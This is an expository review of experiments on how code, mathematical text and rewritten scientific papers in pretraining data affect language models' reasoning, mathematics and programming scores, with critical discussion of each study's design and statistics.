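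## Experiments that add, remove or alter code in training

Training on code makes a model better at writing code. Many developers believe that it also improves general reasoning, and they include code in the training data even for models that aren't mainly for programming. In 2022, Yao Fu and colleagues suggested that training on code was partly responsible for the improvement between two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

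Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training on code. Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so the two differ in how much training they had as well as what kind. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, make a similar objection to an early experiment that seemed to show a benefit from code. The experiment's model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, and the smaller of its two models without code on about 26.5 billion.

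A fair test of how code affects training needs models that are trained from scratch and differ only in their data. With a fixed training budget, adding code means removing other data. The experiment therefore measures whether a token of code helps more than a token of the data it replaces, and the result can depend on which data was removed.

### Changing the share of code

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on English web pages and code from GitHub, using two designs. In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens in total, and the share of code ranged from zero to 90%. In the second, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of prose, and the team added code, up to half of the total. They trained five copies of each model from different random starting points.

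If a model in the first design does poorly, it may have been trained on too little prose. The second design rules out this explanation because the model with code is trained on as much prose as the model without it.

In one test, the models learned to turn sentences into a logical notation that lists who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes roughly `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)`. The hardest questions use familiar sentence structures in new positions. For instance, a phrase like "on the mat" might describe the subject of a sentence when it had described only objects in training. Accuracy on these questions rose with the share of code. Between no code and all code, the best-fit line rises by 14.7 percentage points in the first design and 16.5 in the second. The second figure is an extrapolation, because no model in that design went beyond half code.

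Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code were better at working out which role each word played. They also tested whether code helped only by teaching the models to close their brackets, and found that it made almost no difference to whether the brackets balanced.

The effect reversed when the answer had to be in English. The models learned to rewrite active sentences as passive ones, such as changing "our vultures admired her walrus" to "her walrus was admired by our vultures". In both designs, accuracy on new kinds of sentence fell as the share of code rose.

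The team also tested the models on BigBench, a large collection of varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. Multiple-choice arithmetic improved with more code, especially for long numbers, but in the first design it peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to decline. Scores fell on questions about general knowledge, implied meanings and the shared roots of words. They also fell in the second design, where the amount of prose stayed the same, so a shortage of prose can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that lowering the proportion of prose also weakens a model's grasp of language.

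To test whether these ups and downs were more than chance, Petty and colleagues fitted a line of performance against code share for each task, then shuffled the code shares at random and refitted the lines. On the multiple-choice tasks in the first design, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the best quarter of tasks gained more than chance would explain (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly from chance. Petty and colleagues conclude that code is helpful on balance, but their test better supports the narrower claim that code helps some tasks a good deal and makes results more uneven.

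### Training on code first and prose afterwards

*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence in favour of training on code. The team, mostly at the AI company Cohere, trained 64 models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took the code mainly from the first version of The Stack and removed GitHub and Stack Exchange from the prose data.

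In the simplest experiment, six models with 470 million parameters were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with a different share of code for each model. Reasoning was measured by the average score on 11 tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story or working out what a pronoun refers to. The average was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% above the model trained without code. It stayed near that level up to 75% code, then dropped to 18.3% below the model without code when the training data was all code. Knowledge of facts got worse as the share of code rose, and was 3.4% lower than without code at 25% and 31% lower at 75%.

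These percentages are relative, so a rise from 50 to 51 counts as 2%. The headline results are also relative, and come from models trained in stages. The best variant trained on half code and half prose for 200 billion tokens, then on 90% prose and 10% code for another 200 billion. Compared with a model trained on 400 billion tokens of prose, it scored 8.2% higher on reasoning (53.0 versus 49.0) and 4.2% higher on knowledge (9.9 versus 9.5).

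All the models then went through mid-training, which the team calls cooldown. This stage used 40 billion tokens of selected prose, mathematics, example instructions and code, with code making up a fifth. The table shows the scores before and after cooldown.

| Pretraining | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
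| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then mostly prose | 53.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| All code, then mostly prose | 53.3 | 52.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Most of the advantage disappeared. The model pretrained on prose alone rose from last to second in reasoning, 0.8 points behind the best model, which it slightly beat in knowledge. The model that started with pure code fell from first to last. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, and developers care about the model at the end of training, so the 8.2% figure overstates the practical benefit.

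By the end, however, the "prose only" model had also trained on 8 billion tokens of code. A small amount of code late in training may therefore provide most of the benefit. Aryabumi and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they repeated the third-row model's mid-training without code. Its reasoning score did not improve, whereas mid-training with code had raised it by 3.6%. Its knowledge score rose by 3.1% without code and 10.1% with it.

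Another language model also compared answers to 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code. After mid-training, the best recipe won 37.7% of comparisons against the prose-only model and lost 33.7%, a difference of eight requests.

None of the 11 reasoning tests was about mathematics. The team also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, but the best model solved only 4.1% of them. The models were too weak to show much about whether code helps with mathematics.

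### Removing only standalone programs

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that earlier studies defined code too broadly. They divided their corpus into seven categories, two of which contain code. One holds standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments removed. The other holds text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked problems in finance or science.

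They then trained one model on everything and another on everything except the standalone programs. Both training sets included the mixed text. To keep the total number of tokens equal, they trained the second model on proportionally more of every other category.

As expected, the model without standalone programs was much worse at programming. But it was better at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that including standalone code lowered scores on mathematical tests by 14.38% on average. The size of the effect varied a lot between tests:

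| Test | Change when standalone code is included |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |

Code also lowered scores slightly on two tests of everyday common sense, by 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag.

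Four smaller models in the appendix make it less clear that code does more harm as the mathematics gets harder. Two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which split some of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups at a time. Each cell in the next table gives the score with standalone code, then without it.

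| Model | MATH | OlympiadBench | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 31.6 / 32.9 |
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 36.2 / 38.5 |

All four models did better without standalone code on a 500-problem version of MATH but, contrary to the main result, did better with it on OlympiadBench. The average loss was between 1.3 and 5.0 points. Some of the appendix is also unreliable. The models with 16 and 32 experts have identical averages in four of the five skill categories, although their individual test scores differ.

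Zhao and colleagues describe their corpus as containing 10 trillion tokens, but their models almost certainly trained on much less. They ran 24,000 training steps with 2,048 passages in each, so using all 10 trillion tokens would require passages averaging about 200,000 tokens. The corpus is probably the pool they sampled from, and its size shouldn't make the result seem more reliable.

The safest conclusion from this study is that standalone code slightly reduced these models' mathematical skill at a fixed budget. The evidence that it especially hurts performance on the hardest problems is weak.

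### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in what they count as code, what replaces it, how large the models are, which skills they test and when the code enters training. Researchers have properly tested only some of these differences.

Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation. One-fifth of Aryabumi and colleagues' basic code dataset was markup, and more than half of the markup files were Markdown, which is often used for documentation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the explanatory text in such files produced the gains in reasoning. But they kept their own mixed text in every model's training data, so they did not measure what it contributes.

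Aryabumi and colleagues found indirect evidence for Zhao and colleagues' view that text around code helps with reasoning more than the code itself. They trained several models on code alone, but for one model they replaced 15% of the code with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks. Reasoning improved by 6.3%, while programming got 9.4% worse. None of these models were trained on ordinary prose, though, and the benefit may be smaller for a model trained on plenty of it.

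The replacement for code probably matters at least as much for mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues removed the standalone programs, the model trained on more mathematics and more prose. If code had been a fifth of the mixture, for example, every other category would have grown by a quarter. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra mathematics, as Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge. In the other two studies, prose replaced code. Only Petty and colleagues also added code without removing anything, and their models were too small for hard mathematics.

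In VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, Aryabumi and colleagues say they believe their findings should hold for larger models. They had seen similar trends at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, although the results they discuss for the larger size all come from recipes that include code. Zhao and colleagues found a loss in average mathematics scores at every size they tried. Neither study provides evidence that size alone turns a benefit into a harm, but even their largest models are very small by current standards.

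Some of the results only seem to conflict because the studies used different tests. A model can get better at choosing the end of a story and worse at competition problems. Petty and colleagues' finding that code helps with arithmetic also fits with Zhao and colleagues' results, since multiplying two long numbers means following a fixed procedure, while solving a competition problem requires working out what procedure to use.

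The stage at which code enters training is the factor tested most directly. Aryabumi and colleagues varied it, and this changed the ranking of their models. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the stage, so their results don't show whether code would have done less harm if added earlier or later.

An experiment could separate the two most likely causes by comparing models trained with standalone programs only, with mixed text only, with both, and with neither. Ordinary prose would replace the omitted material, and the amount of mathematics would stay the same. None of the three studies ran this experiment.

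### Physical and social common sense

Training on more code can raise scores on one test and lower them on another that seems closely related. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. They calculated the correlation between the share of code and the score on each test. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises.

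For the larger model, the correlation was −0.77 on PIQA, a test about everyday objects and actions, and also strongly negative on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a described event. But it was 0.51 on a test about people's feelings and motives and 0.35 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with abstract logic.

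The negative results are more convincing than the positive ones. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and none of the positive correlations they report for common sense is that strong. The fall on HellaSwag also matches what Zhao and colleagues found.

It isn't clear that code caused the fall. As code went from 25% to 45% of the mixture, web pages dropped from 65% to 25%, and reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10% to 30%. The drop in web pages could produce the same result, because that is where a model would read about people cooking, cleaning and fixing things. The experiment also had no mixture without code.

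Some effects changed sign with model size. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the correlation went from 0.12 in the smaller model to −0.68 in the larger. Because 0.12 is close to zero, the effect may emerge with size rather than reverse. Either way, the difference is a reason to be careful about using experiments on a small model to choose a mixture for a large one.

### Which other data helps with programming

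A developer who wants a better coding model may also wonder whether to train it on anything besides code.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model without their mathematical data and compared it with the full model. Including the mathematical data raised scores by 37.11% on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and by 11.26% on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. It lowered scores by 6.12% on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, and by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do.

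The smaller models don't confirm the gains. Only one of the four did better on Codeforces with mathematics in its training, and only one on LiveCodeBench. Most of their scores on these tests were below 6%, so a few lucky answers could change the order. Mathematics could plausibly teach skills useful for contest programming, but testing this requires stronger models.

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) tested artificial exercises instead. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of each training mixture. The remaining 30% combined programming requests and their solutions with 12 kinds of exercise that require program-like thinking, such as predicting what a tiny program prints, planning a route through a maze, or applying a list of logical rules.

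After pretraining, every model had the same short fine-tuning on the programming requests. Rubin then gave each model 20 attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests.

| Exercises, as a share of the varied 30% | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| 25% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 15.9% |

A model trained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5% of the problems. Adding a small share of exercises seems to help, but a large share seems to displace more useful data. However, the best mixture solved only five more of the 164 problems than the mixture without exercises. The fine-tuning also used the same collection of programming requests as the pretraining, which favours mixtures containing many of those requests.

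The drop at the other end of the table is easier to trust because scores fall at every step. The models learned most of the exercises well and improved with more training on them, yet the model trained on them most had the lowest programming score in the table. An automatic scheduler that favoured the data expected to reduce loss fastest almost stopped using the programming requests, and its models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points below those trained on fixed mixtures.

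### Changing the form of code and keeping the task

If code does help with reasoning, the cause could be its strict grammar, its meaningful names, its comments or the way it breaks a job into steps. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by damaging one feature at a time.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer programming requests in ten languages, and kept 120,000 requests with their answers. They then made many altered versions of the answers. The examples in the table come from a short Python program that removes the vowels from a text and puts a full stop before each remaining letter.

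| Change | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | `for char in input_string:` | `for var_4 in var_1:` |
| Nonsense keywords | `if char not in vowels:` | `garply i not in baz` |
| Foreign keywords | `for char in input_string:` | `para ch en entrada` |
| Comments from other programs | `# Process and print the result` | `// Queue for processing nodes` |
| Step-by-step prose | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | Append '.' before consonants and convert to lowercase |

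Other versions removed all the spaces, deleted the comments, or turned the program into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a flowchart or an invented programming language. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on general questions, mathematics and code. They ran 3,331 experiments in all.

Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. The exact grammar of a programming language was not essential, since pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and shorter versions that ignored the original grammar often did as well or better. Even code with misleading content remained competitive as long as it kept its regular appearance.

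These results suggest that models benefit from a consistent layout that makes the steps of a procedure easy to see. Flowcharts and programs both have such a layout, and a wrong comment doesn't destroy it. This would also explain why text that surrounds code with explanation worked well in pretraining, but a regular layout is different from a clear explanation, and none of these studies varied the two independently.

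Waheed and colleagues started with models that had already finished pretraining, so their experiment shows what a little more code adds to a model with some general ability, but not which features matter when a model first learns to reason. The programming scores are weaker evidence than the others because GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The team chose this method because their small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, but a judge model can give good marks to an incorrect program that looks right.

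The programming language also mattered, with Python helping more with general reasoning and lower-level languages such as Java and Rust helping more with mathematics. Each single-language set had only about 12,000 examples, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a training mixture around it.

### Mathematics that looks like code

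Zhao and colleagues indirectly tested the idea about structure in pretraining. They trained a small classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to find the passages in their mathematical data that most resembled code in form. These were mostly long worked solutions with indented steps, separate cases and a check at the end. One solution finds every whole number *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1, under headings such as "Setup" and "Key modular reduction".

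Replacing part of the mathematical data with these passages, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, raised average scores on mathematical tests by 17.56%. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29% on the easier GSM8K. Programming scores hardly changed.

This result is more useful to developers than the dispute over removing code, because the method doesn't reduce programming ability. It doesn't prove that layout was the cause, though. The selected passages averaged 2,821 in length, compared with 531 for the mathematical text that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, and they contained more steps of reasoning. Any method that picked long, complete solutions might have worked just as well. A fair comparison would use equally long and detailed solutions written as continuous paragraphs.

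### Why code helps with structured output

Code has a more obvious benefit for models that use tools. A model usually searches a database or runs a program by writing a short message in a fixed format, with many braces, quotation marks and colons. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that these symbols and their usual order are common in code and rare in prose. A model whose training was 65% code therefore starts out giving each symbol in the message a high probability, where a model trained mostly on prose would give it a low one.

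*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* also argues that code teaches the rules of such formats, such as that every opening bracket needs a closing one. Petty and colleagues' finding that code did little for balanced brackets is consistent with this. They fine-tuned their models on the logical notation before testing them, so even the models trained without code had plenty of practice with its brackets. Code is likely to matter more when a model has to use a format without such practice.

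### Tracing an answer back to its training documents

All these experiments compare whole models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead uses influence functions to estimate which training documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer.

The ideal method would be to retrain the model many times, leaving out a different document each time, and see how the answer changes. That would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one document slightly more weight, without retraining:

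1. Take a question and the model's answer. Work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of that answer. The result is a list of numbers, one for each parameter.
2. Take a training document and work out how training on it would push each parameter. This gives a second list of the same length.
3. Adjust for the rest of the training data. If changing a parameter would make the model much worse on other text, the other documents will resist the push, so it counts for less.
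4. Multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. A positive total means that the document made the answer more likely, and a negative total that it made the answer less likely.

Suppose a model had two parameters. The log of the answer's probability rises by 2 per unit increase in the first and by 1 per unit increase in the second. One document pushes the first parameter up by 1 and the second down by 1. The rest of the data resists changes to the second parameter four times as strongly as changes to the first, so the document's push on the second counts for a quarter as much. The document's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1/4) = 1.75, so it supports the answer overall.

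In general, the score is *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*, where *g* is the first list, *d* is the second, and *H* is a table of how sharply the loss on the training data curves as each pair of parameters changes. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to store, so researchers use an approximation.

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 questions that needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

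The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but hardly ever the answers to the reasoning questions. For reasoning, the same documents tended to help with many questions of one type. For example, a document that helped the models find one slope usually helped them find others with different numbers. The useful documents often explained the method or carried it out in code. This suggests that the models had learned a general procedure from examples rather than memorised the answers.

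Code appeared unusually often among the most helpful documents for reasoning. Pages from Stack Exchange, where people explain technical solutions to each other, were more than ten times as common near the top as in a random sample. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that most reduced the likelihood of the answers. Experiments that add or remove all code at once would combine these opposite effects, which may be one reason their results depend so much on the details.

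The method can't settle the dispute about code and reasoning. Each score estimates the effect of slightly changing one document's weight, and adding up the scores of all code documents does not predict how a model trained without code would behave. That model would have trained on other data instead, and its parameters would have changed differently from the start of training. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so the answer to a reasoning question could have appeared in a document outside the sample.

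Each score also applies to a whole document. A Stack Exchange page may contain a question, a formula, a program and an explanation of a common mistake, and its score doesn't show which of these helped. To find out, researchers would have to train models on versions of the page with different parts removed. Waheed and colleagues did something similar with programs, but this experiment would have to start at the beginning of pretraining.

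## Experiments that train on scientific papers

In the best-known early test of research papers as training text, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on arXiv papers alone brought no notable gain on any of its mathematical tests, while training on mathematical web pages brought large gains. The result was surprising because research papers contain some of the most careful reasoning that people have written down, and so seem well suited to training a model for mathematics or science.

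The team, mostly at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, trained separate copies of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a different collection for 150 billion tokens. Two of the collections came mainly or wholly from arXiv: MathPile, which is more than 85% arXiv papers, and a 28-billion-token set of arXiv's LaTeX files. The number of passes in the table is 150 billion divided by the collection's size in tokens.

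| Training text | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| MathPile | 16.9 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| arXiv LaTeX files | 5.4 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| OpenWebMath | 11.0 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek's own mathematical web pages | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 33.1% |

Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because the OpenWebMath copy made more passes over its data than the copy trained on LaTeX files and did far better. The science questions in the last column come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Scores of 9% and 16% probably mean that the copies trained on papers often failed to give a usable answer. Papers rarely pose a question and then answer it, so these scores may understate what the models had learned.

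DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter code model did no better. After training on 40 billion tokens of papers, its score on MATH fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and to 11.1% with the LaTeX files. Its success rate at turning informal proofs into formal ones for the proof checker Isabelle fell from 21.7% to 16.4% with MathPile and to 11.9% with the LaTeX files.

Shao and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. They had not tested larger models, papers mixed with other data, or tasks closer to the papers' content, such as turning a formal proof into ordinary mathematical prose. They also used arXiv papers for 10% of the tokens in their final model's training mixture, so they evidently didn't consider papers useless.

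### A corpus of cleaned and rewritten papers

One possible explanation is that papers contain useful reasoning in a form too compressed for a model to learn from. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "learnability gap" in *Data Darwinism* and try to close it.

The team needed models that had not already trained on papers, so it built two from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 930 billion tokens, of which 80% came from web pages, 11% from code and 8.5% from mathematical collections. The team describes this text as free of scientific content, which is too strong, because the text contained plenty of science even though it included little academic literature. It included mathematical web pages from MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math, and answers from Stack Exchange. The general web text also shrank by less than 3% during preparation, so ordinary pages about cells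 and planets almost certainly remained.

The scientific corpus came from academic books and papers, mostly scanned PDFs, together with existing collections from arXiv, PubMed Central and S2ORC. The extracted text amounted to 601 billion tokens. The team then processed it in three steps:

1. Filtering. Rules and small classifiers removed near-copies, garbled documents, text in other languages and material with no educational value.
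2. Cleaning. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, deleted reference lists, page headers and other clutter, rejoined broken sentences and repaired damaged formulas. This cut the volume by 20%.
3. Rewriting. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, expanded the text by spelling out missing steps, explaining terms and adding analogies. The team did this only for papers, partly because of the cost.

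### What rewriting does to a terse derivation

Suppose a statistics paper contains this sentence:

> Maximising *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ gives *p* = *k*/*n*.

A rewritten version might look like this:

> Suppose a coin comes up heads *k* times in *n* tosses, and we want the chance of heads, *p*, that makes this result most likely. It is easier to maximise the logarithm, *k* log *p* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*), which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same value of *p*. At the peak the slope is zero, so *k*/*p* = (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Multiplying out gives *k* − *kp* = *np* − *kp*, so *p* = *k*/*n*. With 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best estimate is 0.7.

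A reader can check that the algebra follows from the original sentence, but the coin and the idea of taking a logarithm do not appear there. The rewriting model would have to supply them from its own training, which makes the results of the experiment harder to interpret.

### What the scientific corpus added

Qin and colleagues trained two copies of each base model for another 600 billion tokens each. One copy continued with the old mixture, and the other trained on half the old mixture and half scientific text, with twice as much of the scientific text coming from papers as from books.

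The team compared the processing steps on the smaller model. Text that had only been filtered barely improved its scores, even on questions drawn from similar books and papers. Cleaning the text raised the average score by 0.38 points, and rewriting it added a further 0.98.

In the main comparison, which used the fully processed corpus, the smaller model gained an average of 2.12 points and the larger model 2.95. These averages include two tests that the team made from books and papers like those in the corpus, on which the smaller model gained an average of 5.60 points and the larger 8.40. On the 19 standard tests alone, the average gains were 1.76 and 2.38 points. The table shows a selection of the results.

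| Test | Gain, 3 billion parameters | Gain, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | +4.7 | +6.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | +3.3 | +4.4 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | +2.5 | +7.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Questions from similar books | +5.5 | +6.2 |
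| Questions from similar papers | +5.7 | +10.6 |

The scientific text improved scores on general tests as well as scientific ones. On average, the larger model gained 2.3 points on the general tests and 2.4 on the scientific ones, while the smaller model gained 2.2 and 1.4. These averages are calculated from the individual scores in *Data Darwinism*, which don't match some of the category averages it prints. The books may partly explain the general gains, since 59% of their tokens concern the humanities and social sciences. The larger model's biggest gain on a standard test was in medicine, which was also the largest field among the papers, at 39% of tokens.

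Performance on competition mathematics did not improve, which fits DeepSeek's result. However, the copy trained on scientific text got only half as many mathematical web pages as the other copy, so the books and papers may have made up for the missing pages.

The overall average score was highest when scientific text made up half of the mixture, but scores on the matched questions kept rising as its share increased to 100%. A mixture of books and papers did better than either alone.

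### How much comes from the rewriting model

The rewriting model, Qwen3-235B, rewrote papers in pieces of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two each. If an author had defined a symbol three pages earlier, the model could only infer its meaning or rely on its training. It was also instructed to "go beyond the text" with invented examples and analogies, and to connect ideas to the wider field. A model trained on the result therefore learns from Qwen3-235B as well as from the paper.

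The team tried two rewriting models on the same papers. Compared with training on cleaned papers, training on those rewritten by GPT-OSS-120B raised the average score by 0.75 points, and training on those rewritten by Qwen3-235B raised it by 1.27. The choice of rewriter therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show why. A better rewriter may explain the papers more clearly, or it may add more information that wasn't in them.

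Some of what the rewriting model adds is wrong. One of the team's published examples comes from a particle physics paper that lost the names of several particles and units during extraction. The passage describes pairs of pions with a combined mass between 0.488 and 0.508. The rewritten version places the rho meson at the centre of this range, but the rho's mass is about 0.775 in the same units, and the range fits the neutral kaon instead. The model also gave two distances in millimetres, although the extracted passage contained no units. In its commentary, the team praises the added units and doesn't mention the wrong particle.

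Cleaning can also produce text that looks better than it is. In another published example, scanning had turned most of a theorem in a mathematics paper into stray characters. The cleaned version states that a unique process exists "satisfying the required condition", but doesn't give the condition, so the sentence is grammatical but teaches a model almost nothing about the theorem. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning model wrote simplified filler, which they consider safer than inventing the missing mathematics.

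### What the matched questions measure

The largest gains came on the team's own test, Darwin-Science-Eval. Its questions come from documents the team kept out of training, but those documents have the same sources and subjects as the training text, which favours the team's corpus. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether a model learned this kind of material, but a poor one of general improvement.

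The second advantage is that Qwen3-32B, from the same family as the main rewriting model, wrote and checked the questions. A model trained on Qwen's explanations may more easily recognise an answer that Qwen phrased. A version of the test written by people or an unrelated model would show how much this matters.

Every question has seven options, and the source must directly support the correct one. In one example, the right answer restates a lemma about when a certain set must contain something. Choosing it requires specialised knowledge, but the question already contains the correct statement. Neither these questions nor the standard tests measure whether a model can think of such a statement, decide whether it's worth proving and find the proof, as a researcher has to.

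### Experiments without a stronger teacher

Several later experiments offer evidence on whether the benefit of rewriting depends on a stronger model's knowledge, but none repeats the *Data Darwinism* comparison.

A strong model can easily answer from memory when it appears to be reading. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers had a very large Qwen model write questions and answers about public documents. Its reasoning typically ran to 4,000 tokens when the researchers had altered the documents to make memory unreliable, but only 2,600 with the original documents. In one example, the model drafted its answer about a technical standard before it consulted the text, and it could answer the question perfectly without the document.

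A stronger rewriter isn't always necessary, though. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compared several models as rewriters of the worked reasoning used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On the kind of question used in training, the trained model scored highest, at 59.3%, when the rewriter was that same 8-billion-parameter model. Other rewriters led to better results on other measures. The task was answering questions that require several facts, so the result may not carry over to training on scientific papers.

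Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, removed the teacher altogether. Their model reads part of a document, writes a short piece of reasoning and then predicts the next token. It earns the reward

*r* = log *p*(next token, given the text and the reasoning) − log *p*₀(next token, given the text alone),

where *p*₀ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that skips the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Training then makes helpful reasoning more likely.

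The training text was a billion tokens from sources that included academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then averaged 36.0 on mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 for a copy trained on the same text in the ordinary way. Most of the advantage was in science, where ordinary training had lowered the score. The difference in mathematics was only one point.

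So a model can benefit from making implicit reasoning explicit even when it has to produce the reasoning itself. This makes the explanation in *Data Darwinism* more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.98 points came from the papers' own reasoning. Qin and colleagues didn't run two experiments that would test this directly. In the first, the rewriting model would write about the same topics without seeing the papers. If training on that text worked as well, the papers would be contributing little. In the second, the student would be the rewriter.

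### Reconstructing how someone might have written a paper

*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, published by researchers at ByteDance in August 2026, keeps the sections of each paper word for word and surrounds them with a reconstruction of how the paper was written.

For each paper, a model summarises the sections, then uses the summaries to write an overall plan and a request that the paper could have answered. Before each section, it adds a passage about what that section should establish, and before the abstract, it adds a review of the whole paper. For instance, the passage before a section on an experiment with ageing batteries might discuss which rival explanation the experiment has to rule out. The process turned about 30 billion tokens of papers into nearly 60 billion.

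The comparison that best isolates the effect of the added text used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an existing model. Each copy trained on 50 billion tokens and was then fine-tuned on the same writing examples. One copy trained on 30 billion tokens of plain papers and 20 billion of educational web pages. Three others trained on the same web pages and 30 billion tokens of reconstructed writing, which a different model produced for each copy. GPT-5.5 scored the results out of 100.

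| Training before fine-tuning | Writing, average of four tests | Tasks based on new papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| Educational web pages | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| Plain papers and web pages | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Reconstructed by a 4-billion-parameter model | 54.3 | 59.5 |
| Reconstructed by a 9-billion-parameter model | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Reconstructed by a 27-billion-parameter model | 53.6 | 58.9 |

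Training on plain papers hardly changed the overall average, but it raised the score on tasks based on papers by two points. Models trained on the reconstructed versions did better on both measures, even though 30 billion tokens of those versions contain only about half as much original paper text. Two other AI judges ranked all the models trained on reconstructed versions above the rest.

The student may still have been copying from a stronger model, even though the smallest rewriter gave the best average. That rewriter has 4 billion parameters to the student's 7 billion, but it belongs to a newer generation and may know things the student doesn't. The student had also probably already trained on many arXiv papers. If so, the plain papers partly repeated material it had seen, while the added passages were new. The base models in *Data Darwinism* offer a cleaner test on this point.

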